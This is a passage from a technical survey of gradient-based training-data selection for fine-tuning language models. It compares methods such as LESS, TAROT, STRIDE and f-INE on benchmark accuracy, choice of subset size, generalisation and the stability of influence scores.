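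A similarity penalty can also push a model away from its target. *DAiSy* (2026) selects pretraining data by estimated usefulness as the model trains, and its selector kept picking the same documents. Penalising repeats raised the share of the data that a small model saw from 42.6% to 78.5%. Loss on general web text fell from 3.081 to 2.934, but loss on the downstream tasks rose from 3.325 to 3.352. A penalty based on embedding similarity had the same effects, with a downstream loss of 3.369. Pretraining differs from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but the result suggests that variety is useful only if the added examples help with the target task.

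### Why zero is a poor cut-off

Instead of fixing $K$, one can keep every proponent, since a positive score predicts that an example lowers the target's loss, but this may remove almost nothing. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 37,695 tutoring dialogues in ten African languages and scored the dialogues with a dot product at the fine-tuned model. They report in the main text that every score was positive, but in the appendix that most were.

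They then fine-tuned on the 90% of dialogues with the highest influence scores. The average score for overlap with reference answers was 28.45, compared with 28.48 for all the dialogues. With Gemma-3-12B, it was 34.02 compared with 33.97. The lowest-scoring tenth was therefore neither harmful nor particularly useful. There was no random 90% for comparison, so we can't tell from this test whether the ranking was informative.

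Positive scores are easy to get when the examples have something in common. Suppose one weight controls the general style of an answer, another controls a specific skill, and the target's gradient is $(1,1)$. A candidate with the gradient $(1,0.5)$ scores 1.5, and one with $(1,-0.5)$ scores 0.5. The second candidate's score is positive because it teaches the right style, even though it trains the skill in the wrong direction. If every example in the pool teaches that style, the style doesn't help decide which examples to choose. One language model generated all of Belay and colleagues' dialogues from dictionary entries and a set of templates, so they probably had a lot in common.

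BIDS subtracts the column's average score, which gives the two candidates 0.5 and $-0.5$ and separates them correctly. But zero is then the pool's average, so a cutoff at zero would keep about half of any pool, however good or bad it was. The scores can rank examples, but a cutoff at zero can't determine how many to keep, with or without the subtraction.

### Choosing K

Most papers set $K$ by convention. Xia and colleagues kept 5% of their pool, noted that the other 95% might still contain useful data, and left finding the best threshold to future work. Others have used 10% of the pool, a fixed 10,000 examples, or several sizes between 500 and 10,000. These differences make the results hard to compare, because the advantage of selection changes with $K$.

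It is not settled whether the advantage over random selection grows or shrinks as $K$ increases. It must eventually disappear, because every rule selects the same examples when $K$ is the whole pool. Nayak and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as $K$ grew. They also proved an upper limit on it, part of which falls in proportion to $K^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each compressed gradient. With the 8,192 entries that LESS uses, increasing $K$ from 500 to 10,000 lowers that part by only 0.04%, so the theorem is of little use for realistic budgets. The theorem also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which language models don't have.

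In the MMLU results of Zhao and colleagues, the advantage of LESS over random selection grew with $K$, from 0.2 points at 0.5% of the pool to 3.7 points at 5%. Redundancy may explain the difference, since LESS does nothing to keep near copies from filling a small subset. The two experiments also used different benchmarks and selection rules.

*TAROT* includes a version that sets $K$ automatically. It splits the target set into ten parts. For each part, it adds the nearest candidates until the transport distance from the selected examples to the other nine parts starts to rise. It then combines the ten selections. From the *LESS* pool, this kept 0.09% to 0.21% of the examples, or roughly 240 to 570.

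Feng and colleagues compared these tiny subsets with 5% of the pool:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen-2.5-7B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 63.8 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| Random 5% | 64.7 | 60.8 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| LESS, 5% | 65.7 | 62.6 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| TAROT, 5% | 66.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| TAROT, choosing its own $K$ | 65.7 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 68.9 |

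On BBH, the automatic choice of $K$ did better than keeping 5% of the pool for Qwen and worse for Llama, and the MMLU scores barely differed. On the image task, the same procedure kept about 24% of the pool, and keeping less or more gave worse results. The right $K$ therefore depends on how much of the pool is relevant to the target, and a percentage that worked for one pool doesn't reliably work for another.

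$K$ also determines how long the model trains. With Xia and colleagues' training settings, 0.5% of their pool gives only 44 training steps, compared with 424 for 5%. A poor result at a small $K$ may therefore mean that the model trained too little, not that the subset lacked useful examples. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this problem by repeating the selected examples, the most useful ones most often, until each epoch was as long as one with 0.5% of the pool.

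A developer can also try several values of $K$. Each extra value takes one more fine-tuning run, with no need to recompute the scores, but the comparison should use examples that were not used in the selection. When Feng and colleagues tested their procedure on predicting the movement of vehicles, they varied the number of parts from 1 to 20. Performance on the target set fell steadily as they used more parts, while performance on the test set improved until there were ten. Choosing a subset by its performance on the target set would therefore have led to one that matched that set too closely.

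## Do models trained on the selected subset generalise better?

In data selection, a model generalises if it does well on questions from the target task that the developer has never seen. A developer choosing data for MMLU has five worked questions for each of its 57 subjects, and the test is the benchmark's other 18,721 questions. The case for training on the highest-scoring examples has five steps:

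1. A training step on a high-scoring example lowers the loss on the target examples.
2. Scores from the warm-up run still hold in the final fine-tuning run.
3. The benefits of the selected examples add up.
4. A lower loss on the few target examples means a lower loss on unseen questions.
5. A lower loss means more correct answers.

Earlier experiments found that estimates of a single step's effect are usually accurate to about 10%, and that rankings change little after the early part of a warm-up run. The benefits of individual examples don't add up when the subset contains near copies. Even if the influence scores were exact, it would be uncertain whether gains on the target examples carry over to unseen questions, and whether lower loss leads to higher accuracy.

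### From the target examples to unseen questions

The two-weight model shows how training can lower the loss on the target set without improving generalisation. Suppose the right weights for a task are $(1,1)$, and the target set has a single example with input $(1,1)$ and answer 2. The pool contains A (input $(1,0)$, answer 1), B (input $(0,1)$, answer 1) and a new example G from another task, with input $(1,0)$ and answer 2. At the starting weights $(0,0)$, the target's gradient is $(-2,-2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, A and B score 0.2 each and G scores 0.4.

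A developer who can keep only one example keeps G. Training on G until the loss stops falling moves the weights to $(2,0)$ and reduces the target's loss from 2 to zero. The task also includes the questions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose answers are both 1. The loss on each is 0.5 both before and after training. The target's loss can't be used to tell the weights $(2,0)$ from the correct ones, because both predict 2 for the target.

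Nayak and colleagues prove a bound that describes this problem in general terms. It says that the loss on the test set is at most the sum of five quantities:

- the transport distance between the selected subset and the target set;
- the transport distance between the target set and the test set;
- the model's remaining loss on the subset it trained on;
- a sampling term that shrinks as the subset, target set and test set grow;
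- the smallest combined loss on all three sets that training on any $K$ examples from the pool could achieve.

Selection rules are meant to reduce the distance between the subset and the target set, but they cannot reduce the distance between the target set and the test set, which was the problem with G. The remaining loss on the subset is large if its examples are noisy or contradict each other, and the smallest combined loss is large if the pool lacks the skills the task requires.

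The bound gives no usable number for a real model. It assumes that the loss is a power of the distance between the predicted answer and the right one, which is not true of the token loss. It also relies on a result for random samples, but a selected subset is deliberately not random. The most unrealistic requirement is the size of the target set, which must be more than a constant times $\delta^{-(d+2)}$ examples for the bound to hold with probability $1-2\delta$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each example's vector. For a probability of 80% and the 8,192 entries that LESS uses, that is a constant times $10^{8194}$. Even with ten entries it would be a constant times $10^{12}$, and the target sets in these experiments have between 8 and 81 examples.

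Few experiments have tested this step separately. Studies of language models usually report the loss on the target examples, which the developer has already used to choose the data, or the accuracy on unseen questions. Jain and colleagues found a lower loss on unseen examples in most of their experiments, but they used an unusually large target set. In their vehicle experiment, Feng and colleagues showed that a subset can match the target set too closely.

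### From a lower loss to more correct answers

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model prefers, while the loss depends on how much probability it gives the right one. Suppose a model answers two questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.10. It gets one question right and has an average loss of 1.48. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.45. The average loss has fallen by nearly half, to 0.76, but the model now gets both questions wrong.

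Written-out answers weaken the connection further. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference answer given the correct earlier tokens. At test time, the model continues its own text, so a mistake in the first line of a calculation affects everything after it. Fine-tuning can also lower the loss by making stock phrases such as "the answer is" more predictable, without improving the reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that gradients respond strongly to an answer's format, so data that lowers the loss in this way could easily receive high influence scores.

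Xia and colleagues tracked loss and accuracy across checkpoints of all three models and found that lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy. They list this as a limitation of LESS and cite earlier work suggesting that the two are less closely related after instruction tuning than in base models. They suggest replacing the loss with a measure closer to accuracy, since their derivation works for any measure that has a gradient, but they did not test this.

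### What LESS achieved

Measuring accuracy on unseen questions tests all five steps at once. The table gives the main results for LESS and the three comparisons that a selection experiment needs. Scores for models fine-tuned on 5% subsets are averages over three runs.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
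| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

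LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points (2.5 on average). Xia and colleagues describe the gain as 2 to 5 points, but four of the nine gains were below 2 points.

The 5% subset beat the full pool in five of the nine cases, including all three with Mistral-7B. One of the other two was Llama-2-13B on TyDiQA, where the lead of 0.3 points was no larger than the standard deviation between runs. A lead over the full pool can come partly from training on less data. On BBH, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the full pool lowered its score from 54.9 to 53.0, while fine-tuning on a random 5% gave 54.5. The smaller amount of data therefore accounts for half of the selected subset's 3-point lead.

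LESS beat the untuned model in seven of nine cases. The exceptions were the MMLU scores of the stronger models, which every kind of fine-tuning lowered, though selection made the drop smaller. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pool may contain nothing more that would help these models on MMLU. On TyDiQA, fine-tuning on a random 5% of the pool raised the scores of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by 6 to 7 points, about twice the further gain from selection.

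The target examples also served as worked examples in the test prompts, so the models already had some guidance on the task. Xia and colleagues used the same examples to choose which epoch's checkpoint to test. With only nine examples for TyDiQA, that choice could introduce some bias, but they report that it did not affect the comparison between methods.

The LESS paper compares its method with random selection and three simpler ways of selecting data for Llama-2-7B. BM25 matches words, DSIR matches short word sequences, and RDS compares the model's internal representations of the last token. Averaged over the three benchmarks, LESS scored 49.3, BM25 46.7 and random selection 46.0, while DSIR (42.5) and RDS (42.8) did worse than random.

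Two further tasks show how much depends on the contents of the pool. With ten target examples for each, the scores were:

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 39.2 |
| Random 5% | 17.0 | 41.0 |
| LESS 5% | 21.0 | 48.0 |
| Full pool | 30.5 | 44.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the model trained on the selected subset scored 4 points higher than the model trained on the full pool. On GSM8K, it scored 4 points higher than the model trained on random data but 9.5 points lower than the model trained on the full pool. Xia and colleagues explain that the CoT part of the pool has many examples close to GSM8K, so a 5% budget discards a lot of useful data. The scores may have ranked the examples well, but the budget was too small for this task.

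### Distance, loss and accuracy

A good result for LESS doesn't show which part of the method produced it. Nayak and colleagues separated how a method represents examples as vectors from how it chooses among them. They compared three representations: the compressed gradients that LESS uses; RDS+, which averages the model's hidden states over all tokens and gives later tokens more weight; and EMBED, which uses a separate sentence encoder.

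Their pool had about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, a later version of the mixture that Xia and colleagues used. The target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, a set of programming problems called Codex, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The researchers first tested whether a subset's distance from the target set predicts how well a model trained on that subset performs. For each representation, they ordered the whole pool by round-robin selection and cut the list into ten equal bands, from closest to the target set to farthest. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the top 500 examples of each band, which gave ten models for each pair of task and representation.

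When distance was measured with gradients, the loss on the target set rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest, and the closest band gave the lowest loss on every task. The other two representations, RDS+ and EMBED, showed weak or inconsistent patterns. The farthest band gave the lowest loss with RDS+ on BBH and with EMBED on MMLU-Pro.

Accuracy on unseen questions also fell as gradient distance increased on four of the five tasks. But when Nayak and colleagues compared the closest bands, the EMBED subset scored better than the gradient subset on four of the five tasks, even though its loss on the target set was much higher. Gradient distance therefore ordered subsets well within its own ranking, but the subset with the lowest loss often did not have the best accuracy.

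They then cut the closest band into ten smaller bands and repeated the experiment. Gradient distance still predicted the loss on the target set, but the differences in accuracy were small. Many subsets from the closest tenth of the pool worked about equally well, so the exact order near the top of the ranking seems to matter little. This may be why, in earlier experiments, the data selected with approximate scores was often as good as the data selected with exact ones.

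With 500 examples, batches of 128 and two epochs, each model took only about eight training steps. A first-order score should be most accurate over so few steps, so its strong link with loss might weaken in a longer run.

### Larger budgets and other selection rules

In a second experiment, Nayak and colleagues kept round-robin selection and varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples. They trained three models for each setting and compared them with models trained on three random subsets. Selecting with gradients gave the lowest loss on the target set for all five tasks. RDS+ and EMBED sometimes gave a higher loss than random selection, especially at the larger budgets.

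Gradient-based selection gave clearly the highest accuracy on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was the most accurate on GSM8K at every budget, although gradient-based selection had the lower loss there. On Codex, random selection was competitive at the larger budgets. The Codex test has only 148 problems, and its size alone gives a single model's score a standard error of up to 4 points, so small differences on that task are weak evidence.

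RDS+ and EMBED became more competitive as the budget grew. Nayak and colleagues suspect this is because these methods select longer examples than gradient-based methods do.

The selection rule also affected accuracy. With gradients as the representation, round-robin selection tended to be most accurate at small budgets, while the transport rules KNN-KDE and unbalanced transport did better at larger ones. The maximum rule from LESS was consistently less accurate on three of the five tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to LESS, because Nayak and colleagues treated every target example separately instead of averaging within subtasks, as LESS does. But it suggests that LESS could have gained more from its gradients with a different selection rule.

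Experiments with smaller scoring models suggest the same gap between loss and accuracy. SmolLM and SmolLM2, each with 135 million weights, selected data for Llama-2-7B that matched or beat random data on all five tasks. At higher budgets, subsets chosen with small proxies beat those chosen with Llama-2-7B's own gradients on three of the five tasks. But a scoring model's size does not reliably predict how well it selects data. A Pythia model with 160 million weights did no better than random on several tasks. In the TyDiQA experiments of Xia and colleagues, data chosen with three Pythia models gave Llama-2-7B scores of 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. Scores from one model family may therefore not help another, even when they work well within their own.

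### Newer models and a different pool

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and a newer base model has less to gain from instruction data. Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. Gradient distance predicted the loss on the target set for all four. For SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which have had much more pretraining for their size, it less consistently predicted scores on tasks such as BBH and Codex.

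Gradients with round-robin selection still gave the best accuracy on most tasks across these models. On MMLU-Pro, though, the untuned Qwen3-4B beat the fine-tuned versions. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool may lack examples that could improve the model further, or that benchmark questions may have leaked into the pretraining data, which would inflate the untuned score.

The main experiments exclude MMLU itself because scores on it had largely stopped improving with more training. The averages therefore cover tasks where fine-tuning still has some room to help, and a developer whose model already does well should expect smaller gains.

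Changing the pool affected the results more than changing the model did. Nayak and colleagues replaced Tulu V2 with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, programming and multilingual data, and repeated the experiments on five models. Gradients still predicted the loss on the target set, but RDS+ and EMBED now often matched or beat gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and no selection rule was consistently best. Random selection was competitive when more examples were selected, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the quality of the pool.

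On BBH, gradient selection had a clear advantage with the Tulu V2 pool but not with Dolci. TyDiQA was the only task where it stayed ahead with both pools and across models. TyDiQA answers are short phrases from a passage, and gradient selection favours short examples in the target's format. This match in format may explain the consistent advantage.

Choosing one subset for all five tasks gave much the same results as choosing a separate subset for each, at least with Llama-3.2-3B, the only model tested this way.

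Across these experiments, gradient scores reliably identify data that lowers the loss on the target examples, but training on that data improves accuracy only for some combinations of task, model and pool. These results are compatible because the tests measure loss on the examples used to choose the data and accuracy on questions the method never saw.

### Studies in which random selection was hard to beat

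Two large comparisons from 2024 found that random selection worked about as well as most elaborate methods. They are the strongest evidence against data selection in general, but only one tested an influence score, and it did so in an unusual way.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* compared six methods, including LESS, on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples, most of them generated by models, and the English part of WildChat has more than 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The experimenters used each method to select 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them for three epochs. They tested mathematics, reasoning, programming, factual knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions, and averaged the scores:

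| Pool and model | Untuned | Five random subsets | LESS | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 43.2 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 43.2 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

LESS did worse than the worst of the five random subsets in three of the four settings. It failed most severely on WildChat with Qwen2-7B, where fine-tuning on the LESS subset lowered the score on GSM, the school mathematics test, from 72.4 for the untuned model to 60.5. Each of the five random subsets raised it above 80.

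The reason may be the target set. The experimenters wanted a model that was good at everything, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target set, rather than examples of a particular task. The best match for a random sample of the pool is another random sample, so random selection had the advantage. Ranking by influence could only move the subset away from that mix, towards whatever kinds of example scored highest. None of the target examples came from the five benchmarks. The result shows that LESS is a poor way to choose general-purpose data, but it is only weak evidence about choosing data for a known task. The experimenters note that the effectiveness of LESS depends heavily on the quality of its target set.

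Choosing the highest-scoring examples within each of many clusters, instead of from the whole pool, was meant to make the subset more varied, but it helped only a little. It raised the LESS average on OpenHermes by 0.9 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.5 for Llama-3-8B, and both results were still below the worst random subset.

The experimenters got better results with a much simpler rule, grouping the pool into clusters and choosing examples by length within each, since long examples seemed to help most. With Llama-3-8B, this scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, above every random subset, but with Qwen2-7B it was no better than random. Gradient selection favours shorter examples, which may be another disadvantage when the goal is broad ability.

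In the study's significance tests, no method was significantly better than random selection, and the $p$-values for LESS were between 0.45 and 0.86. These tests compared scores across different benchmarks, which can differ by 50 points, so they were unlikely to detect a real gain of 2 or 3 points. The range of scores from the five random subsets is more informative, but it also gives no clear evidence that LESS is better than random selection.

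*Chasing Random* tested four selection methods, none of which used influence scores: ratings by GPT-3.5, choosing the longest responses, a measure of how difficult an instruction is for the model (Cherry), and DEITA, which combines a quality score with a check for similarity. The experimenters fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on subsets of four instruction datasets, with budgets of up to 10,000 examples, in more than 60 configurations.

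On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges which of two responses is better, only DEITA consistently beat random subsets. Cherry was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst for choosing 10,000. The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU alone, but competitive when scores were averaged over seven similar tasks. At the largest subset size, methods that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, although researchers use both to measure how well models follow instructions.

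These contradictions arise because general instruction following involves many abilities, and a subset that improves one can weaken another. The overall result therefore depends on which abilities the test includes. The experimenters distinguish selection for general instruction following from task-specific selection, for which they cite LESS, and conclude that selection seems more useful when the objective is known.

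In a second baseline, the experimenters drew random examples only from those that none of the methods had selected. Models trained on these usually did worse than all the others, so the methods had identified useful examples. An ordinary random sample also contains some useful examples, which was often enough for it to match the selected subsets.

The experimenters also compared models fine-tuned with LoRA and models whose weights were all trainable, and found no clear relation between the two sets of IFEval scores. For LESS, Xia and colleagues used LoRA in both the warm-up and the final training, so their accuracy gains may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

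### When matching words works as well

Random selection is much easier to beat when each task has its own target set. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of 100,000 examples and 66 target tasks, all from the FLAN collection. For each task, every method ranked the whole pool, and the experimenters fine-tuned a new copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each method's top 1,000 examples. They scored the models' answers by word overlap with the reference answer.

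The STRIDE paper compares its method with LESS, TF-IDF, LoGra and AirRep. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare ones more weight, LoGra is a fast version of influence functions, and AirRep is a text encoder trained to predict the effect of training on a group of examples. STRIDE fits small adjustments to the model's activations that imitate training on different subsets, then uses them to calculate each example's influence.

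In a separate test on the same collection, they measured how well most of these methods predict the loss after retraining on random subsets. The table shows both results:

| Method | Correlation with the loss on FLAN | Word overlap after training on the selected 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not applicable | 43.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 49.5 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 49.5 |
| LoGra | 0.133 | 49.9 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.7 |
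| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.7 |

All five methods beat random selection by about 6.5 to 7 points, a larger gain than LESS made in any of its original nine cases. But the methods differ from each other by less than half a point, which is too little to rank them when scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 23 points. TF-IDF was almost useless for predicting the loss, yet it selected data as good as LESS did. The selection experiment did not include TracIn, whose correlation with the loss was 0.148, slightly below that of LESS.

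This is probably because the pool contained many examples of each target task. FLAN builds its examples from templates, so examples of the same task share a lot of wording, and a word-matching method can find them without gradients. Xia and colleagues chose a pool with no obvious examples of their target tasks, and word matching gained only 0.7 points over random selection, while LESS gained 3.3. The extra computation for gradients therefore seems most worthwhile when the useful examples don't look like the target, as with the English question that LESS chose for a Bengali one. A developer whose pool already contains the task can try word matching first, since it takes almost no computation.

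## How stable are the scores and the resulting models?

Two developers could score the same pool for the same task and get different subsets, because each warm-up run starts from its own random seed. One developer could also fine-tune twice on the same subset and get two models of different accuracy. Stability can therefore mean several things. A method may choose the same examples when a developer repeats the scoring run, or when the wording of the target examples changes slightly. Models fine-tuned on its subsets may also vary less from seed to seed than models fine-tuned on random data. None of these properties guarantees the others, and none guarantees accuracy. For example, choosing examples in alphabetical order gives the same subset every time, whether or not those examples help with the task.

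### Repeating the scoring run

The random seed determines the order of the training examples, the initial LoRA weights and, in LESS, which 5% of the pool the warm-up run uses. A different seed gives different checkpoints, and so different gradients and scores.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, with the same data in the same order except that the first two images of class 1 swapped places. One of these images got a high influence score when it came earlier and a much lower one when it came later, as A and B did in the two-weight model.

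Panda and colleagues then trained with several seeds and compared the images each scoring run selected, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 1,000 examples with 800 in common have a Jaccard similarity of 800/1,200, or about 67%. The similarity between runs was low for TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, which scores examples from randomly projected gradients. It was much higher for f-INE, the method they propose.

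TracInCP scores don't depend directly on the order of the training examples, but they do depend on the checkpoints, which vary with the seed. Su and colleagues found that the top tenth of the ranking changed noticeably within 40 steps of a single run. Rankings from separate runs would probably differ more.

Top-$K$ selection can make consistent choices that produce poor models. Su and colleagues drew three pools, each half GSM8K problems and half Dolly pairs, and selected the top 1,000 examples for GSM8K. In all three pools, plain top-$K$ selection took only GSM8K problems, most with prompts of 30 to 66 words. The resulting models solved 26.3% of the test problems, compared with 38.9% for models trained on random examples. The best results came from a balanced rule, which took half of the subset from each source and spread it over four ranges of prompt length.

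### Testing for an effect instead of averaging

Averaging the scores from several runs would make them steadier, but Panda and colleagues argue that an average hides how much an example's effect varies between runs, which a developer needs to know. For example, if removing example $d_1$ always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing $d_2$ raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect, the average gain is 0.1 points in both cases.

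A developer who will train only once should remove $d_1$, since removing $d_2$ does nothing nine times out of ten. But if the developer trains ten models and keeps the best one, removing $d_2$ is better. The chance that at least one of the ten runs benefits is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so the best model gains 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for removing $d_1$.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a hypothesis test. Imagine training many models with an example and many without it, and then trying to tell from a model's behaviour on the target which group it belongs to. If even the best test does little better than guessing, the example has no effect that stands out from the randomness of training. Every test has a false alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of models trained with the example that it assigns to the other group, and a miss rate $\beta$, the share of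 models trained without it that it fails to recognise. The influence is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. A false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% give $\mu=1.64+0.84=2.49$. Guessing with a 5% false alarm rate misses 95% of the time, which gives $\mu=0$.

For arbitrary distributions, $\mu$ depends on the threshold the test uses, and two examples like $d_1$ and $d_2$ may swap ranks as the threshold moves. Panda and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in the limit of many training steps. Each step adds a little randomness, and the combined effect approaches the difference between two normal distributions whose means are $\mu$ apart, much as sums of random variables approach a normal distribution, so one number describes the whole trade-off. The proof assumes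 many nearly identical steps, which is questionable for a short fine-tuning run whose gradients change quickly at the start.

Training hundreds of models for each example would take far too much compute, so f-INE uses the checkpoints of one run:

1. At each checkpoint, compute the average dot product between the target's gradient and the gradients of a random batch that includes the example.
2. Do the same for a random batch without the example.
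3. Subtract the corresponding values for a second model trained alongside the first, which removes trends that both share.
4. Try every threshold for telling the two collections of numbers apart, and keep the value of $\mu$ furthest from zero.

TracInCP and LESS add up an example's similarities to the target over the checkpoints, so their scores depend only on the average similarity. The new score also depends on how much the similarity varies between checkpoints. The two kinds of score would agree about an example with a steady, moderate similarity, but they can disagree if the similarity is near zero at most checkpoints and very large at a few.

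### What the test found in instruction data

Panda and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instruction pairs. They added 50 pairs with negatively slanted responses for each of two subjects, Joe Biden and abortion. Training on these pairs raised the rate of negative answers about Biden by 40% and about abortion by 60%. They then ranked the training pairs by their influence on ten multiple-choice questions about each subject, with the negative option as the answer.

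For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted pairs, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. One pair that only f-INE placed near the top was a mostly warm short story about Biden's childhood with a few cynical phrases. The pair's two collections of similarities had almost equal averages, but only one had a long tail of high values.

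Panda and colleagues also repeated the training with three seeds and divided the standard deviation of each example's score by the absolute value of its average. Over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. Part of the difference may come from the measure itself, because an example with an average score near zero gets a very large ratio even if its rank hardly changes. LESS scores can be close to zero, like the 0.04 for the childhood story. The paper compares the selected sets directly only on MNIST.

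Steadier scores did not always find more bad data. In an MNIST test with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE beat TracIn by only 0.05%. f-INE also needs many more gradients. The main language-model experiment used 100 checkpoints, and results got worse with 80 or 60. With 100 checkpoints, the *LESS* pool would need 27 million gradients instead of 1.08 million. At the speed Xia and colleagues reported, computing them would take 50 days on one GPU, not counting the second model. The method is practical for checking a few thousand examples but not yet for selecting from a large pool. Panda and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning a model on the examples with the highest f-INE scores improves its performance on a target task.

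### Using disagreement between models

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, measure variation between models instead of between checkpoints. They attach five sets of LoRA weights, each with its own random start, to one frozen copy of GPT-2 and train them for two epochs. For each example, $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average lengths of its gradient over the five models in the first and second epochs, and $V_2$ is the variance of the five lengths in the second. The score is

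$$u=\frac{G_1-G_2}{G_1}\cdot\frac{1}{V_2},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor is large for examples that the models learn quickly, and the second is large for examples on which the models agree.

Suppose an example's average gradient length falls from 4 to 1, so the first factor is 0.75. If the five final lengths are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is 0.004 and the score is about 188. If they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.5, the average is still 1, but the variance is 0.79 and the score is 0.95. The score depends mostly on how closely the models agree. An example that the models barely learn, with a first factor of 0.05, would score 12.5 with the smaller variance, well above 0.95.

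The formula also removes the effect of gradient norm from only one of its factors. If every gradient of the first example were ten times larger, the first factor would not change, but the variance would be 100 times larger and the score would fall from 188 to 1.9. The score may therefore favour long responses, whose gradients tend to have small norms.

Yuan and colleagues selected 5% to 15% of two collections of 52,000 pairs and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on them. Two language models judged the answers. In 19 of 24 settings, the method matched or beat both random selection and Superfiltering, which ranks examples by their difficulty for a small model. Leaving out the variance usually lowered the results. But the method has no target set, so these results concern general instruction following. Yuan and colleagues do not report whether five new sets of LoRA weights would select the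 same examples, which was the original reason for accounting for randomness in the score.

### Rewording the target examples

A target set for mathematics can begin each problem with "Solve the math problem below" or with "Work through the problem and give the answer". A developer would expect the same subset either way. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the target examples for each of five benchmarks, keeping the questions and answers and changing the instructions or layout. They selected the top 5% of a pool of about 330,000 pairs for each version and averaged the Jaccard similarity over the ten pairs of subsets. The table also includes CIGA, their own method:

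| Target task | Llama-2-7B, LESS | Llama-2-7B, TracIn | Llama-2-7B, CIGA | Qwen3-4B, LESS | Qwen3-4B, TracIn | Qwen3-4B, CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 62.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 58.5% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 55.5% | 68.1% |
| BBH | 68.9% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| GSM8K | 46.1% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 22.6% | 28.2% | 49.3% | 18.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
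| Average | 48.2% | 49.1% | 58.3% | 40.0% | 35.7% | 48.7% |

Rewording the target set replaced about a third of the examples LESS selected for Llama-2-7B, since a Jaccard similarity of 48% means that two subsets share about 65% of their examples. For GSM8K on Qwen3-4B, the subsets shared less than a quarter of their examples. Two random 5% subsets would have a Jaccard similarity of only 2.6%, so the selections still overlap more than they would by chance.

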